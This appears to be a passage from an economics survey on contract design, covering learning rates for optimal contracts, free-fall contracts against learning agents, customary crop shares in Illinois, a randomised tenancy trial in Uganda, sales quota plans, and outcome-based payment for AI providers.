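A grid of payments fails for contracts of other shapes because raising one payment slightly can lead the agent to choose a much worse action. In the earlier example, paying an extra 0.01 for a reward of 5.1 made him switch to action 4. Zhu and colleagues find that small changes are sure to avoid a large loss of profit only when they move every payment towards the reward itself. They therefore cover the space of contracts with narrow cones that point in that direction, which takes far more trials. With m possible results, their method has regret of order S^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), which is almost proportional to S when m is large.

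Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found the exact rate up to logarithmic factors, S^(m/(m+1)), where m is the number of possible results. They also found and repaired a gap in Zhu and colleagues' proof that learning must be this slow. Only the differences between payments affect the agent's choice, so the principal has m − 1 numbers to learn. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates mean the following in the worst case.

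| Contracts she considers | Average loss per round after a million rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, any number of results | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Any payments, 2 results | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Any payments, 3 results | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| Any payments, 5 results | 0.10 | 1 million |
| Any payments, 10 results | 0.28 | 100 billion |

The rows use different benchmarks, because a principal who learns a share is compared only with the best share. In the three-action example, with all amounts divided by 7, the best share earns 0.43 per round and the best contract 0.50. With three results, a million rounds are enough for the principal to earn more by learning the best contract than by learning a share. If a task with ten results had the same gap of 0.07, she would do better to learn a share. Ai and colleagues similarly conclude that when organisations grade performance,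 finer grades may allow a better contract but make it harder to find.

The gap narrows if the principal knows or sees more. Ai and colleagues report that the method of Chen and co-authors (2024) needs only a moderate number of trials if more effort makes better results more likely and has diminishing returns. In principle, it also helps if the agent has few actions. According to *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026), an algorithm by Bacchiocchi and co-authors achieves regret of order mⁿS^(4/5) over S rounds with m results and n actions. But with ten results and three actions, this bound is useful only after about 10¹⁵ rounds. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show in their work on approximate best responses that the dependence on the number of results persists when the agent chooses only roughly what is best for him.

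The best share also becomes easier to learn. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) describes a result by Dütting and co-authors in which the principal observes her expected profit from each share, without noise. Her regret over S rounds is then only of order log log S, which is about 3 for a million rounds. In Høgsgaard's setting, she learns from a sample of agents instead of by trial, and picks the share that would have earned the most on the sample. However many actions and results there are, she needs about as many observations as she would to estimate the profit of one share fixed in advance.

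### An agent who learns by trial

The agents in these rounds change, and each one knows what is best for him. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles. The same agent stays for all S rounds and learns by experience, while the principal knows the task. The motivating example is a worker who joins a new team and has to discover how much effort is worthwhile.

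An agent may use a "mean-based" rule, under which he almost never takes an action that would have earned him clearly less in total so far than another. If the contract stays the same, he soon settles on his best action, and the principal earns the usual profit. She can earn more by changing his share of the output over time.

In the three-action example, the best fixed share earns the principal 3 per round. Suppose instead that she offers a share just above 1/2 for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and nothing afterwards. The table shows roughly what each action would have earned the agent in total.

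| After round | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | What he does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 | action 3 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | action 2 |
| 750 | 0 | 250 | 0 | action 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −500 | – |

During the first half, the agent takes action 3, which gives him a slightly higher payoff than the alternatives, and the principal earns 3 per round. When the pay stops, action 3 loses him 2 per round and action 2 only 1, so he switches to action 2. He needs the remaining 500 rounds to learn that he would be better off not working, and during those rounds the principal collects 4 per round without paying him. She averages 3.5 per round over the whole period, as much as she would earn from the best nonlinear contract in a single round. The agent's losses in the second half cancel his gains from the first.

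Guruganesh and colleagues call this schedule, one share for a while and then zero, a free-fall contract. They prove that when the principal uses only shares, some free-fall contract is optimal for her. The agent responds to the average share so far, so a share offered early influences all his later decisions. If she offered nothing for the first 500 rounds and 1/2 for the rest, the average would reach 1/4 only at the end, and he would stay at home throughout.

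The schedule also does better than a fixed share in the paper's example, yielding 5/12 per round compared with 1/3. It remains best for nonlinear contracts if the principal can only scale all payments up or down together. If she can also change their proportions, she can sometimes do better.

### Promises about future shares

In a free-fall contract, the principal pays the share she announces in each round but makes no commitment about later rounds. She profits from dropping the share to zero because the agent judges actions by their past pay and does not consider what she will do next. An agent who foresaw the drop, or who believed the zero share when he saw it, would stop working as soon as the share fell to zero. The model is therefore a poor description of a salesperson who has just read that his commission is gone, and a better one of a worker who never sees the pay rule and has to infer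 it from what he receives.

A more careful learner checks, for each action, whether he would have done better by replacing it with another one every time he used it. In the example, replacing action 2 with staying at home would have saved him 500, so he would not have kept taking it for so long. If no such replacement would have made the agent better off, the principal also cannot earn more from any schedule of contracts than from the best unchanging contract. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) traces this contrast between the two kinds of learner to general work on repeated games by Deng, Schneider and Sivan.

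Even so, the naive agent can also gain from the changes. Suppose his three actions bring in 4, 7 and 14 on average at costs of 0, 1.5 and 6.75. The best fixed share is zero, which earns the principal 4 and the agent nothing. To get the third action she would have to give up 3/4 of the reward, leaving her only 3.5. With a free-fall contract she can offer just over 3/4 for two thirds of the rounds and then nothing. She earns 3.5 and then 7 per round, or 4.67 on average. The agent nets 3.75 and then loses 1.5 per round, which leaves him 2 on average. His unpaid work at the end makes up for the generous share she gives him at the start, and the better action creates enough welfare for both to gain. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such tasks are not rare coincidences, and that in some of them both parties gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

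The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. In the three-action example, if the relationship lasted 2,000 rounds instead of 1,000, the agent would stay at home for the second thousand and the principal's average would fall to 1.75, below the 3 from a fixed share. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the advantage she can guarantee over the best unchanging contract shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

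## Fixed shares and bonuses in real contracts

In the models so far, the best share depends on what the agent's work costs him and what it brings in, but people writing real contracts rarely seem to work it out case by case. Real estate agents in the United States usually get 6 percent of the sale price. Lawyers who work for a contingency fee often take a third of what the client recovers, and nothing if the client loses. A franchisee, who runs a shop under another company's brand, typically pays a royalty of a few percent of sales and keeps the rest. Many tenant farmers give their landlord half of the crop.

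Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, observe that people who share revenue or profit tend to use simple rules and vary them less across agents, markets and years than standard theory implies. The worst-case theories do not resolve this puzzle, because Carroll's share, √(c/R), should also differ between a good field and a poor one.

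Pure shares are less common in sales than textbook examples suggest. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) cites a 1998 study in which about 24 percent of firms paid a pure commission. The rest used some form of quota, a sales target that affects a salesperson's pay once it is reached.

### Half the crop

Farming is a good place to examine uniform shares because soil scientists can estimate how much each field should yield. In 1995 the agricultural extension service in Illinois surveyed tenants, who reported 1,704 contracts. Of these, 55 percent divided the crop and 41 percent charged a fixed rent per acre. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied the 935 crop-sharing contracts. The parties could have set separate shares for corn, soybeans and wheat, but almost all used one share for every crop, and over 90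 percent gave the tenant either a half or two thirds.

| Tenant's share | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Southern soil is poorer on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn the same. But the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and tenants on both get the same share. Southern tenants also get more than northern tenants on soil of the same quality, although southern wages are lower.

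Other terms of the contracts do not make up the difference. Tenants almost always supply the machinery, and 717 of the 757 tenants who get half of the corn pay half of the fertiliser. Better farmers also do not seem to farm better land, since output per acre rises with soil quality no faster than on test plots farmed by a standard method. A tenant on good soil therefore earns more for the same work. In a companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, Burke and Young confirm that tenants' net returns rise sharply with the quality of the land.

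### Custom

Young and Burke attribute the pattern to custom. In their model, landlords renegotiate from time to time and are more likely to choose a contract if it earns them more, if it uses a simple fraction, and if their neighbours use it. In a numerical example, shares come in steps of 10 percent and a tenant must earn at least 32. The north has good and medium soil, and the south has medium and poor soil.

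| Soil | Value of the crop | Smallest share the tenant accepts | His pay at that share | His pay at the regional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, good | 85 | 40% | 34 | 42.5 (50%) |
| North, medium | 70 | 50% | 35 | 35 (50%) |
| South, medium | 70 | 50% | 35 | 42 (60%) |
| South, poor | 60 | 60% | 36 | 36 (60%) |

Landlords who ignore their neighbours offer the shares in the third column. When Young and Burke simulated 200 farms whose landlords cared moderately about conformity, most northern farms settled on 50 percent and most southern farms on 60 percent. Tenants on the same medium soil then earn more in the south, as they do in Illinois.

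A stronger taste for conformity makes shares more uniform within each region, but the two regions still have different shares. A single share for the whole state would have to be 60 percent, because tenants on poor soil need that much, and each northern landlord would lose 7 or 8.5 by adopting it. With two regional shares, only farms near the border have a different share from some of their neighbours.

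The landlord is assumed to be able to monitor the tenant's work, so the share provides no incentive in the model. Young and Burke also could not test their rule for how landlords choose, because they knew only which county each farm was in. They point instead to laboratory games that Roth and co-authors ran in four countries in 1991. One player proposed how to divide some money, and the other could accept or reject the offer. Most offers were round numbers. The second player's decision depended on how far the offer was from the most common one in that country, not on its absolute size.

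### Effort on both sides

In *Customs and Incentives in Contracts* (2009), Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck use data on more than 3,000 farm contracts and conclude that the shares are best explained as a response to moral hazard over many inputs, rather than by custom. For example, a tenant who gets half of the crop but pays for all of the fertiliser stops buying when another dollar's worth adds less than two dollars to the crop. If he pays for only half of the fertiliser, he buys until another dollar's worth adds just one dollar, as an owner would.

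Contracts in northern Illinois fit this rule well, but those in the south fit it less well. Among tenants who get two thirds of the corn, 25 of 88 pay two thirds of the fertiliser cost and 29 pay all of it, while 85 of 89 pay for all their seed. The rule also does not explain why the tenant's share is so often a half, because it requires only that his share of the crop equal his share of the cost.

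In franchising, both parties have to make an effort, so each needs part of the revenue. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine show that a linear contract can then be optimal and that the parties may gain little or nothing by tailoring it to each agent.

A small example shows why. Suppose each unit of effort brings in 3 if the franchisee makes it and 1 if the franchisor does, and effort e costs either of them e²/2. With a share α, the franchisee chooses an effort of 3α and the franchisor 1 − α. An entry fee divides the gains, so the best share is the one that makes their total gain,

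9α + (1 − α) − (3α)²/2 − (1 − α)²/2,

as large as possible. This is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. In a market where both efforts bring in twice as much, the best share is still 90 percent, because only the ratio between them matters. With a more capable franchisee, who brings in 4 per unit, it rises to 94 percent. But if the franchisor keeps offering 90 percent, the total gain falls by only 0.2 percent, which would hardly pay for negotiating a separate contract.

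This explains why a chain charges all its shops the same royalty. It is less helpful for Illinois farmland, where the crop share jumps from one region to the next even on similar soil.

### What happens when the share rises

Every theory in which the share provides an incentive predicts that an agent with a larger share works harder. Ordinary farm records are a poor test of this, because landlords may give larger shares to better farmers, so Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard: Experimental Evidence from Tenancy Contracts*, assigned shares at random. They worked with BRAC, a development organisation that was renting plots of about half an acre to young women in Uganda. BRAC offered every tenant the same contract, which let her keep half the crop, and 304 tenants in 237 villages signed it.

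The researchers then randomly divided the villages into three groups. Tenants in the first group kept their half share. In the second, BRAC raised the share to 75 percent. Tenants in the third kept half and were promised a payment at harvest that did not depend on the crop, and for some of them a lottery decided its size. The third group was needed because a larger share also brings a tenant more income and more risk, either of which could change how she farms. All the tenants had already accepted a half share, so the better terms could not attract a different kind of farmer.

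A tenant who owes part of her crop has a reason to hide some of it, so agriculture students visited the plots shortly before harvest and estimated the crop from sample squares. The larger share made much less difference in the tenants' own reports than in the students' estimates.

| Tenant's share | Average value of the crop | Tenant's part | Landlord's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $95 | $48 | $48 |
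| 75% | $151 | $114 | $38 |

The larger share raised output by about 60 percent. Tenants who instead got the extra payment grew crops worth only about $5 more than tenants with a plain half share did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Burchardi and colleagues conclude that the incentive raised output, not the extra income. The comparison is less clear for tenants whose payment was certain, who grew $18 more than those with a plain half share. The trial was too small to show that they did worse than tenants with the larger share.

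Tenants with the larger share spent more than twice as much on fertiliser as those with a plain half share, owned about 30 percent more in tools, and got eight days of unpaid help from family and friends on top of the usual twelve or thirteen. They did not report working longer hours themselves. The fertiliser and tool findings are less secure than the output findings, because they weaken if the tenants who left the study differed even modestly from those who stayed.

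Tenants with the larger share also took more risk. They grew more peanuts and tomatoes, whose yields depend heavily on rain, but no more beans, which are safer. In theory, a larger share could lead a risk-averse tenant to take either more or less risk, because it makes her richer and so more willing to take risks but also exposes her to more of every loss. The increase in output was four times as large at the 90th percentile as at the median. Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the extra output to greater inputs and half to greater risk-taking.

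Although output rose, the landlord's part of the crop fell by a fifth. The tenant's share rose by half and output by about 60 percent, so output grew by roughly 1.15 percent for each one-percent increase in the share. If this rate held at every share, a landlord would earn the most by giving the tenant 1.15/(1 + 1.15), or about 53 percent, of the crop. This estimate is rough because, allowing for sampling error, the extra output could plausibly lie anywhere between $20 and $93, which corresponds to best shares between 32 and 63 percent.

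The trial covered two growing seasons in an area where formal crop-sharing is uncommon. In the second season, BRAC told the tenants their new terms three months late. The students measured the plots of 228 of the original tenants in the first season and 192 in the second. The share of tenants missing from the measurements was similar in all groups, and the effect on output remains under various assumptions about them.

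### Salespeople who choose their moment

In sales, the usual alternative to a flat share is a plan whose rate rises with the amount sold. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes the plans common in companies that sell large software systems to businesses. A salesperson earns a low percentage until he reaches his quota, a higher one after that, and much higher ones if he goes far beyond it. The count starts again every quarter or year.

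Suppose a plan pays 2 percent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 8 percent on everything above that. A salesperson who sells four systems for $500,000 each, one per quarter, earns $40,000. If he closes all four deals in the same quarter, he earns $100,000. Even if he gives every customer a 10 percent discount to sign by the end of that quarter, he still earns $84,000, while the company loses $200,000 in revenue. With a flat 5 percent, he would earn $100,000 at full prices whenever the deals closed, and every discount would cost him money.

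Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found this behaviour at a leading software vendor. According to Kwak, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000. Larkin calculated how each salesperson's earnings would have changed if each deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, and how much extra discount salespeople gave when the timing suited them. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue, about as much as it paid in commissions.

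One of Kwak's readers, who had worked in the industry for 25 years, objected that the discounts come from managers trying to meet quarterly targets, because salespeople seldom have the authority to cut prices by 30 percent. Managers must have approved many of these discounts. But Larkin's estimate depends on each salesperson's own gain from closing a deal in a particular quarter, and pressure from managers at the end of every quarter would not explain that result.

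Similar patterns appear in company accounts. Oyer's *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* compared manufacturers' sales at different points in their fiscal years, which do not all end in the same month. After allowing for ordinary seasonal changes, sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle. Many industries also charged lower prices towards the end, but this accounted for only part of the rise. Chung and colleagues report that Oyer's later 1998 article concluded that the harm from shifting orders between periods outweighs any benefit of quotas.

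Company-wide totals make it hard to distinguish orders that salespeople have moved from orders they have won by working harder. Chung and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Thomas Steenburgh that used records for individual salespeople and found that the extra effort outweighed the shifted orders. Analyzing the combined figures might have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Companies where bonuses raised sales

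Chung and colleagues studied 348 salespeople at a large maker of office equipment from 1999 to 2001. They earned a monthly salary of about $3,585 and a commission of 1.5 percent, plus a bonus of $1,500 for meeting the quota in each of the first three quarters and $4,000 for meeting the annual quota. They earned a further 3 percent on sales beyond the annual quota.

The researchers could not observe effort, but they could see how sales changed as each person got closer to a quota or fell behind. They used these changes to estimate how much salespeople disliked effort, then simulated other pay plans. The actual plan brought in 20.8 percent more revenue than a plain commission of 1.5 percent would have. Much of this difference reflects higher pay. The actual plan brought in 4 percent more revenue than a commission with the same total cost to the company would have.

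Without the plan's extra commission on sales above the annual quota, revenue would have fallen by 13.3 percent, with the largest drop among the best salespeople. Removing the quarterly bonuses would have reduced revenue by 5 percent, mainly because the weakest salespeople would have fallen too far behind to have a chance at the annual bonus.

Chung and colleagues found no sign that salespeople moved orders between quarters, and managers said they watched closely for it. The company also based new quotas on the results of a larger group, so selling more did little to raise a salesperson's own target. The 4 percent gain was therefore estimated for a company that guarded against the usual ways of exploiting a quota. It is also a simulated figure, because the company never switched to a plain commission.

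Another company did remove its quotas. Misra and Nair's *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics* analyses three years of data on 87 of its salespeople. According to Chung and colleagues, the company had paid no commission above a ceiling and had raised the quotas of people who sold a lot, which gave its best salespeople two reasons to sell less. After it adopted a new plan based on the analysis, revenue rose by 9 percent, or about $12 million a year. Rigoglioso (2011) gives the gain as $1 million a month.

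Other field studies have found mixed effects:

- Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail teams who earned a bonus at one sales level and higher commission rates above others. Teams sold more on days when they could reach one of these levels. They also often stopped right where the rate went up, although each further sale would have paid them more, as if they treated the level itself as a goal.
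- *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* reports an experiment with daily instead of monthly quotas. Weak salespeople sold more because they no longer gave up late in the month. But salespeople sold more cheap items and fewer high-margin ones, which reduced the firm's profit.
- Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships. Some dealerships got their bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. Sales at these dealerships fell by 5 percent, a loss of $45 million in four months, partly because the scheme gave them more reason to manipulate their results.
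- Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, looked at sales managers who have quotas of their own. When they were close to reaching one, they were more likely to keep poor performers and to lower their quotas. Benson attributes 13 to 15 percent of such decisions to the managers' own interest, in data from 244 firms.

### In the laboratory

Company records do not show how an employee would have done on a different pay plan, or why he chose his current one. In an experiment by Ian Larkin and Stephen Leider (2012), participants could choose between a linear and a nonlinear plan. Overconfident people were more likely to choose the nonlinear plan, even though many of them earned less that way and had clear feedback on their performance. This fits Larkin's suggestion, reported by Kwak, that accelerating commissions attract overconfident salespeople, who then work harder than their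 real chances justify.

An older experiment by Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt (1987) compared a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount per unit, with a tournament, which pays a prize to whoever produces more. Average effort was close to the theoretical prediction under both, but effort varied much more between people in the tournament.

### Paying for AI by results

AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge a subscription or a price per token (a short piece of text). In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand that uses an AI system to write material for an advertising campaign. They suggest paying the provider according to the campaign's profit or the audience's response instead, so that the provider gains when the customer does.

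A price per token can also encourage the provider to save money at the customer's expense. Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out that the customer sees only the text, so a provider can secretly use a cheaper model than the customer expects. They propose payments that depend on an automatic quality score and that work even if the customer does not know the provider's costs. They calculated, using data from standard tests of language models, that these contracts cost the customer only slightly more than contracts designed with full knowledge of the provider's costs. The payments are derived from a statistical test of whether the provider used the better model, and they are closer to the classic contract that pays for evidence than to a fixed share, which requires a result with a monetary value.

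### Which theories fit

The software deals show the value of a steady incentive, an idea that Holmstrom and Milgrom build on, as do Carroll and Meng. The deals are weaker evidence for Carroll's theory of unknown actions, because the software industry has long known that salespeople time their deals and companies have kept their accelerating plans anyway. Kwak guesses that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as a pay cut, so changing the plan would cause more trouble than it was worth.

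The office-equipment company fits the classic theory of a well-informed principal. Its managers knew their territories and watched for shifted orders, and its bonuses brought in more than a plain commission at the same cost. This is also consistent with a worst-case theory, since a principal who can rule out the harmful actions does not need a fixed share to protect her. Distinguishing the two theories would require comparing otherwise similar companies that differ in how much they know about their agents. None of the studies of sales pay described here does so.

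The size of the share is also hard to interpret. Hurwicz and Shapiro's case for an even split could explain why northern Illinois uses a half share on good and poor soil alike, but custom explains this equally well, and the Ugandan figures suggest that a half is also close to the most profitable share. The southern shares are more informative because Hurwicz and Shapiro's argument does not allow for three fifths or two thirds, whereas Young and Burke expect landlords to move to such simple fractions when they have to give up more than half.

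The explanation based on risk, in which the tenant gets only a share because the landlord can bear a bad harvest more easily, has less support. Allen and Lueck (1999), in *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, note that agricultural economists routinely assume that farmers are more averse to risk than landowners, but that there is little evidence for the theory's predictions about their contracts. In the Ugandan trial, tenants with a larger share chose riskier crops, but the researchers varied the share, so the result does not show why landlords choose the shares they do.
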